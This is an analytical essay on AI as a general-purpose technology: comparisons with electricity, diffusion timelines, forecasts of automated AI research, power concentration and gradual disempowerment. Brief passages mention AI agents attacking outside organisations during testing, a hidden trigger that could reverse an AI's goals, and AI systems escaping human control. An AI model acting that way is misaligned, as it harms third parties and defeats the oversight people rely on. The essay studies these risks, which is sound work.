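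Michael Horowitz likewise compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He expected that AI would probably spread faster to armed forces around the world if commercial firms kept driving its development and military algorithms stayed close to civilian ones. This could narrow the gap between the United States and China, and between other countries too, though he presented this as only one possibility. Image recognition, for instance, could help armed forces that were already wealthy, and computing might cost so much that only the richest states could afford the most advanced systems. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he still expected AI's general-purpose character to limit the advantage of moving first in most applications, but he added that effective military use could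 require considerable organisational change.

Ding and Dafoe replied to this argument that adopting a technology takes more than buying it. After acquiring a dynamo, an army still has to find uses for electricity in dozens of units, meet the different requirements of each use, and maintain the equipment. They concluded that, for AI, a wide base of ordinary engineers matters more than star researchers or the most advanced systems, because someone has to adapt general models to particular military tasks.

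They argued that a general-purpose technology reinforces the existing balance of power only if the leading armed forces also have better links to civilian industry than their challengers do. A country with a great AI industry would gain little if its army could not work with that industry.

Much of the disagreement disappears once one separates capability (what an AI system can do) from adoption and effect. Horowitz's prediction is most plausible for capability, because trained models are software, which is far easier to copy than a power station. Two groups that otherwise disagree in 2026 both expect capability to spread. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, whose argument appears below, think highly capable models will remain widely available. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think that if a company soon trains an AI system that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able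 to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. An army that got a model in either way would still need the people and procedures to use AI throughout its operations, which is the step Ding and Dafoe consider decisive.

Ding has since applied the argument to whole economies. Asked about his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* in an interview (Wang, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*), he said that the countries that led past industrial revolutions spread new general-purpose technologies across their entire economies, but did not necessarily monopolise the most advanced inventions. This is why he emphasises education and training.

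### The forecast for the 2050s

Ding and Dafoe argued that most writers had greatly underestimated how long AI would take to transform military power. Influential articles had converged on an estimate of ten to twenty years. Ding and Dafoe thought these writers had confused rapid progress in a technology with its rapid adoption. American industry began to benefit substantially from electricity in the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions. If the present wave of AI began with the deep learning advances of the early 2010s and follows the same timeline, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s.

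The forecast is conditional on AI repeating electricity's history. In 2021 they added the caveat that technological adoption in general might be accelerating, and cited evidence that the wait for a productivity boost from a new general-purpose technology has become shorter over time. In 2023 they mentioned only the evidence about the shorter wait. Dafoe wrote in 2022 that AI would probably transform societies faster than most earlier general-purpose technologies. His statement is compatible with the conditional forecast, but it implies that he did not expect AI to repeat electricity's history, which makes the 2050s closer to a late estimate than to a best guess.

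The result also depends on the starting point. Counting four decades from the spread of large language models in the early 2020s gives the 2060s, while counting from the AI research of the 1950s gives the 1990s. The history of electricity does not show which of these moments corresponds to the dynamo.

### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make a broader economic argument for expecting AI's transformative effects to take decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from adoption and diffusion. They also call electricity "normal", so the word does not imply a small impact.

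They give several reasons why better methods do not quickly change the economy. Where mistakes have serious consequences, developers can expand real-world testing only gradually. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades of a similar cycle of testing and improvement. Organisations also have much knowledge that nobody has written down, and new knowledge about medicines or economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies rightly limit.

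Adoption figures can also be misleading. About 40% of US adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. But a computer was expensive, while trying a chatbot costs little, and the figures don't show how many hours people spend using each. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, depending on the measure, generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer.

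Their argument weakens when it moves from economic effects to risk. They write that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in methods matters little. In the incidents of 2026, however, AI agents attacked outside organisations while companies were still testing the agents. Slow diffusion gives an economy time to adapt, but it protects less against systems that can cause harm before anyone adopts them.

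By November 2026 the emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace, but they now describe identifying a bottleneck as only the starting point. If clinical trials limit how fast AI can produce cures, the next question is whether regulators and researchers can speed up trials without making them less safe. On this view, the length of the delay is partly a policy choice, which a forecast based on electricity cannot account for.

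### Whether AI will automate AI research

The strongest challenge to the comparison with electricity comes from forecasts that AI will soon do AI research itself. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

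Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is close to 2 raised to the power 0.8 (1.74). METR said it would not be surprised by an overall factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation would then put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. The lower figure would be much less alarming, so the argument depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one company. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

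The estimate concerns how fast a company's work advances when it uses AI, so it is evidence of AI's effect as well as its capability. But AI spreads unusually easily in an AI company, because the staff understand the tools, most of the work is already on computers and there is no old factory to rebuild. Fast adoption there is weak evidence of how quickly a hospital or an army will change.

Evidence also suggests that the last step towards full automation is hard. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. They see a growing gap between performance on such work and on tasks whose results are easy to check. This does not contradict METR's estimate, because agents can greatly speed up human researchers by writing code and running experiments while still being unable to replace them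 in choosing the questions and judging the answers, which the forecast for 2027 also requires.

If AI can do research and engineering, the comparison with electricity becomes weaker for two reasons. First, AI could help improve itself, whereas human engineers set the pace at which electrical technology improved. Second, much of the forty-year delay was the time people needed to work out new factory layouts, develop complementary machines and train electricians. AI could do some of that complementary work itself, including adapting general models to particular uses. The industrial dependency hypothesis would then need revision as well, because a wide base of human engineers would matter less, and access to computing power and the best AI systems would matter more.

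Other causes of delay would remain. Factory owners in the 1910s kept their old plants because the buildings were still usable, and American naval officers resisted radio because it weakened their authority. Faster research would not have removed either reason. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that AI's effects on the economy would still be gradual even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. Their argument is most convincing where use depends on physical equipment, public trust or permission from people who may lose power. It is less convincing for cyber operations, where the targets are already online and an attacker can gain an advantage before most of society has adopted AI.

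## Concentration of power and control of AI in the 2022 framework and after

Ding and Dafoe's study of electricity was about which countries gain from AI. Dafoe had also written about who gains within a country, and about whether rulers will still need the cooperation of the people they rule. In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe named six factors that help determine how liberal and democratic a government is, and that AI might change: the distribution of wealth, and technologies for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action.

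### Rulers, citizens and companies in the 2018 agenda

Dafoe thought that search queries, emails, location data and face recognition would soon reveal a great deal about people's behaviour, intentions and social networks. This information would first strengthen whoever can use it, most plausibly governments. Autonomous weapons could strengthen them further, because a dictator would no longer need the consent of officers and soldiers to crush a protest. Their power to refuse has historically been one check on leaders.

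He also gave examples that point the other way. Personal AI advisers could make it easier for citizens to take part in politics. Software could find people who share a neglected political position and help them act together. For instance, a voter might promise to back a third-party candidate if 40% of the electorate did the same. Surveillance could also leave privacy largely intact if cryptography let investigators search data for evidence of crime without reading it.

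Dafoe suspected that AI advisers would arrive late, because a good one might need close to human-level generality. Governments could then have better surveillance for years before citizens had anything comparable. Some help for citizens has come sooner. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Dafoe described Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which uses language models to summarise a group's political views and draft a statement its members can accept. The company reported that the system found better common ground than people hired to do the same job. But this was an experiment, not yet a tool that citizens can rely on against their own government.

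AI could also concentrate wealth. Dafoe expected it to reduce labour's share of national income, which would increase inequality because capital is distributed much more unequally than wages. He also thought AI was creating, or at least accompanying, natural global monopolies, such as Google in search, Facebook in social networks and Amazon in online shopping. A company with better AI attracts more customers, their data improves its AI, and each extra customer costs it little.

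Countries without such companies might spend heavily on national champions, a policy known as AI nationalism. If governments taxed AI companies to pay for retraining displaced workers, the companies might leave, and countries might then compete to offer the lowest taxes. Dafoe asked whether a global tax system could prevent this, or whether AI assets are too hard to move for the problem to arise. Data centres lend some support to the second possibility because they are hard to move, but companies can still choose where to build new ones. He expected such economic questions to matter most until AI offers a strategic military benefit, after which security concerns would dominate or heavily shape them.

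### What makes a technology strategic

Governments that worry about security have to decide which technologies deserve their attention. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) proposed a test, which they summarised in a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × rivalry between nations

Importance is how much an asset contributes to economic or military strength. The externality is a cost or benefit to the nation that individual firms or military branches do not take into account. Rivalry is how far that cost or benefit falls on one nation and not on its competitors. Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry platoons need machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy these weapons, so the state does not need to give them special attention. Basic science has large external benefits, but rival nations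 share them, so it scores low on rivalry. Integrated circuits score highly on all three factors.

Ding and Dafoe distinguished three kinds of externality, which they called logics:

- *Cumulative.* Early leaders gain advantages that keep others out. Chinese makers of aircraft engines still lagged behind the top producers despite state support, because development is expensive and experience counts for a great deal.
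- *Infrastructure.* The asset benefits many users, so no single one invests enough in it. In the 1930s Germany had more advanced radar than Britain, but its navy did not share the work with its air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them and no fighters took off to intercept them.
- *Dependency.* A few suppliers could cut a country off. In the First World War, a British blockade stopped Germany from importing Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives.

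All three apply to AI, but Ding and Dafoe consider infrastructure the most central, because investors in AI, like the makers of electric motors, collect only part of the gain they create. They cite a study of six general-purpose technologies that found large, long-term government investment was necessary to speed up commercial development.

They think dependency receives disproportionate attention, perhaps because research on economic statecraft has concentrated on trade and financial sanctions. Their example is chipmaking equipment. American firms had about half the world market, so export controls could put pressure on China. But the industry is also cumulative, and lost Chinese sales could help European and Japanese competitors get ahead.

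Part of the case for public investment now looks weaker. AI companies spend so much on models and data centres that underinvestment there is hard to believe. Underinvestment is more plausible in the training, standards and reorganisation that other industries and armed forces need before they can use AI well. Ding and Dafoe give a precedent from the 1980s, when US weapons systems used some 400 programming languages and variants, and the individual services "ferociously resisted" standardisation.

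### The three lenses of 2022

In 2022 Dafoe brought his ideas together in a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He described AI through three theoretical lenses, as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology. Each is roughly a special case of the one before, though he called the nesting imperfect. He drew five properties from the history of general-purpose technologies and expected AI to share them:

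- *Growth.* They make existing processes cheaper and new ones possible, so everyone could gain if the winners compensated the losers.
- *Disruption.* They move wealth and power between groups, firms and countries. The costs are often hard to identify, which makes it hard to insure people against them.
- *Conflict.* People who expect to lose may resist, by anything from lobbying to revolution, and states may fight over an expected shift in power.
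- *Strategic value.* Many of them are essential to national power, and using their mature forms is close to a necessary condition for being a great power.
- *Dual use.* Their peaceful and military applications are hard to separate, which makes arms control difficult.

These properties imply only that AI will shift power. Dafoe relied mainly on the other two lenses to conclude that power will become more concentrated.

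| Lens | Historical examples | How power might become concentrated | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology | Steam engines, electricity | Countries and groups that use AI well gain wealth and military strength at others' expense | Compensation for the losers, paid out of growth |
| Information technology | Printing, the telegraph, radio | Large firms have lower average costs, and leaders can monitor and command more people directly | Information is easy to copy, and encryption protects private communication |
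| Intelligence technology | Bureaucracies, markets, military general staffs | Employers and rulers no longer need human labour and support | AI that makes people's work more valuable |

Dafoe also used the information lens to draw a historical parallel to the loss of officers' consent. The telegraph and radio let superiors give orders from a distance, which sharply reduced the independence of ambassadors and ships' captains. Autonomous weapons would let commanders do without subordinates altogether.

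### Fixed costs and running costs

The economic part of the information lens depends on the difference between fixed and marginal costs. Suppose an online service costs $1 billion to develop and then $1 for each user. With 100 million users, the average cost is $10 + $1 = $11. A rival with the same costs but only 10 million users averages $100 + $1 = $101 per user, so it cannot match the leader's price without a heavy loss. Network effects add to the advantage, since people prefer a service that others already use.

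Dafoe wrote that inventing and training a model often takes orders of magnitude more computing than deploying one instance of it. That can still be true, but AI companies now run a great many instances. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running its models, with revenue of $4.5 billion.

High running costs reduce the larger firm's advantage without removing it. If each user in the example cost $50 instead of $1, the averages would be $60 and $150. The smaller firm's average cost would be 2.5 times the leader's, down from about nine times, but the gap would still be $90 per user. Anthropic spent 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on running models in 2025 and another 91 cents on training. With twice the revenue and the same training budget, it would have spent 46 cents per dollar on training. Running costs may have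 fallen as a share of revenue since then. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, cites an 85% margin from the company's 2026 prospectus. If that figure is comparable with the 40% margin behind Epoch AI's estimate, running costs are now 15 cents per dollar.

Long-term contracts also turn some running costs into nearly fixed costs. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. Few newcomers could make such commitments. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these commitments also endanger Anthropic itself, because its customers can leave at any time.

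So far the result looks more like an oligopoly than the natural monopolies of the 2018 agenda. Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI only 10 to 15%. But their share may grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on computing is increasing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

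Dafoe offered the counterpoint that information technology may make consumption more equal even as it makes incomes less equal. Information is easy to copy, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of serving one more user, which is often close to zero. A billionaire uses much the same navigation apps, films and social media as someone on a median wage. High running costs weaken this counterpoint more than the argument about concentration. If an AI agent's work is expensive to provide, rich people and large firms can buy far more of it than others. Even equal consumption would not mean equal power, because using an app gives people no say in how its owner runs it.

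### When AI replaces people

Dafoe's intelligence lens covers anything that improves an entity's ability to solve cognitive tasks, from an abacus to a bureaucracy. Such technologies have both replaced human thinking and made it more valuable. For example, mechanical calculators replaced human calculators but made other mathematical skills more valuable.

The political consequences depend on whether AI mainly makes human labour more productive or mainly replaces it. In Dafoe's account, the past two centuries may have favoured workers and liberal institutions because industrial machinery made human labour more productive, and knowledge economies then rewarded educated, free workers. National power came to depend on citizens' skills and support. If AI does the work instead, strikes do employers little harm, and a government that can raise its revenue from AI companies and keep order with machines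 has little need of its citizens' support.

Dafoe used this argument to answer a common objection to his fear that competition will erode human values. The objection is that technology and competition have been good for people so far. Dafoe replied that this may be because people were useful. He added that life did not obviously improve after earlier transitions such as the adoption of farming.

He treats the balance between replacing and complementing people as an open question, so his argument identifies a danger without predicting that it will happen. People's influence also does not depend only on their economic usefulness. Retired people in democracies have considerable power without working, because they have votes and legal rights. But they live among workers who expect to retire, and nobody knows how well votes and rights would survive if rulers needed hardly anyone's cooperation.

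### Misalignment as a principal–agent problem

Through the intelligence lens, the alignment problem is a form of the principal–agent problem familiar to economists. This problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who may have different interests and often knows more about the work. Dafoe's examples include the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron and President Kennedy's struggles with his military chiefs during the Cuban missile crisis. An advanced AI agent could be harder to manage than any of these people because it might be vastly more intelligent than the principal as well as better informed, and the principal "may not even know what questions to ask".

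Dafoe connects misalignment to the concentration of power. Societies have only partly solved the problem of controlling corporations, armies and political parties, and he expects it to become entangled with the problem of controlling AI. A perfectly obedient AI system could strengthen an unaccountable ruler or company, and a disobedient one would endanger even its owner.

It also suggests remedies that already work on people to some extent, such as oversight, transparency and protection for whistleblowers. But these depend partly on the agent being human. An employee usually fears dismissal or prison and has motives that others can roughly guess. In the interview, Dafoe said that AI systems might have goals very different from human ones, and that a hidden trigger could in principle reverse a system's goals. He was discussing cooperation among AI systems, but the point also applies to a person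 supervising one. Good institutions can make misbehaviour easier to catch, but they don't solve the problem of building an agent with the right goals.

Dafoe called the intelligence lens the least developed of the three, yet wrote that it "arguably illuminates the most important impacts" of AI. This is a significant concession about the general-purpose technology lens, because someone who reasoned only from steam and electricity would miss what Dafoe considers the largest changes. Electricity's history helps to explain why AI will spread widely, shift power and provoke conflict. But electricity never made decisions or pursued goals, so its history gives no reason to expect machines that replace human judgement or escape human control. Dafoe's concession is consistent with the rest of the chapter, because AI can be a general-purpose technology and still have important properties that others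 lack.

### Whether competition leaves societies a choice

All these dangers would be easier to avoid if societies could decline to use AI in harmful ways. Dafoe's doctoral research was on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices do. He returned to it in the 80,000 Hours interview, when he was Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance. Critics of determinism had said that technology only gives societies options. Dafoe replied that military and economic competition forces societies to take them, because once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must adopt it or risk losing their resources to that group.

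His main case is Japan. In his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan lost the technology. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and after about fifteen years of upheaval Japan's new leaders set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

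Constructivists, who study how people's ideas and decisions shape technology, object that "technology" does not act and that particular people always make the choices. Applied to AI, the concern is that calling its arrival inevitable discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe answered that people who want to change history need a realistic idea of what is possible, so they can direct their effort where it will have a lasting effect. He also argued that both sides can be right at different scales, because researchers who study a single invention closely find decisions and accidents, while those who compare centuries find patterns that no individual chose.

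The Japanese case supports Dafoe's mechanism but also shows how slowly it can work, since Japan, protected by the sea, kept to its choice for two centuries. Dafoe accepted that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. In *No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, criticalmaas also warns that any argument of this kind risks survivorship bias. Some complex civilisations fell to rivals with simpler technology, and many successful societies left few traces for historians to count.

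The argument can also serve the interests of those who make it. Dafoe's chapter mentions that Mark Zuckerberg prepared to tell the US Congress that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, an appeal to competition that defends concentrated power. Dafoe also works for one of the companies in the AI race. This does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence of competitive pressure in each case.

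Dafoe used a model called a war of attrition to estimate how much risk competitors might accept. Two sides keep raising the risk until one gives up, and both bear that risk. Under standard assumptions, each side's expected loss is on average a third of what the prize is worth to it. For example, if each side's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average valuation is 1/2 and the average expected loss is 1/6. Dafoe concluded that leaders who valued victory as highly as avoiding nuclear war should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Because a third is an average, the leaders who care most about winning would accept more. He thought a real race could be much worse than the one in the model, because leaders may be overconfident or unable to see how much risk the other side is taking.

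Dafoe therefore thinks alignment is not enough and wants more work on cooperation, both among AI systems and among the people and states that use them. If competition is as powerful as he believes, agreements that change its terms are the most valuable remedy, but among the hardest to reach.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take the worry about human usefulness further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden takeover by AI. People influence the economy, culture and the state through deliberate means such as voting and consumer choice, and also because these systems have always needed human work and participation. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces people, and competition discourages any firm or state from holding back alone.

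Much of this is already in Dafoe's 2022 chapter, including the role of human labour and the possibility that competition will favour autonomous AI systems with undesirable values. The main difference is who ends up with power. The 2018 agenda mostly describes power moving from the public to leaders and owners. Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass to AI systems, so that even the people nominally in charge lose control.

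Which outcome is more likely depends partly on whether owners can reliably direct their AI systems, which is a principal–agent problem. If they can, they may become more powerful than any earlier elite. Otherwise, they will lose power along with everyone else. Competition might cause this loss even with fairly obedient systems, if companies that check their AI's decisions can't keep up with those that don't. Competition law and taxes on capital could limit owners' power, but they would do less to restore human influence over institutions that no longer need people.

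Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for technological determinism. He argues that their scenario includes feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise and fight back, and thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause abrupt social change before the technology arrives.

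Dafoe's framework is less open to this criticism, because resistance by people who expect to lose is one of his five properties. The 2018 agenda cites a study of European countries in which people whose jobs were easier to automate supported redistribution more strongly. If Dafoe and Kulveit and colleagues are right about where human influence comes from, workers, soldiers and officials will have much more bargaining power if they resist before AI replaces them, while they can still withhold their cooperation.
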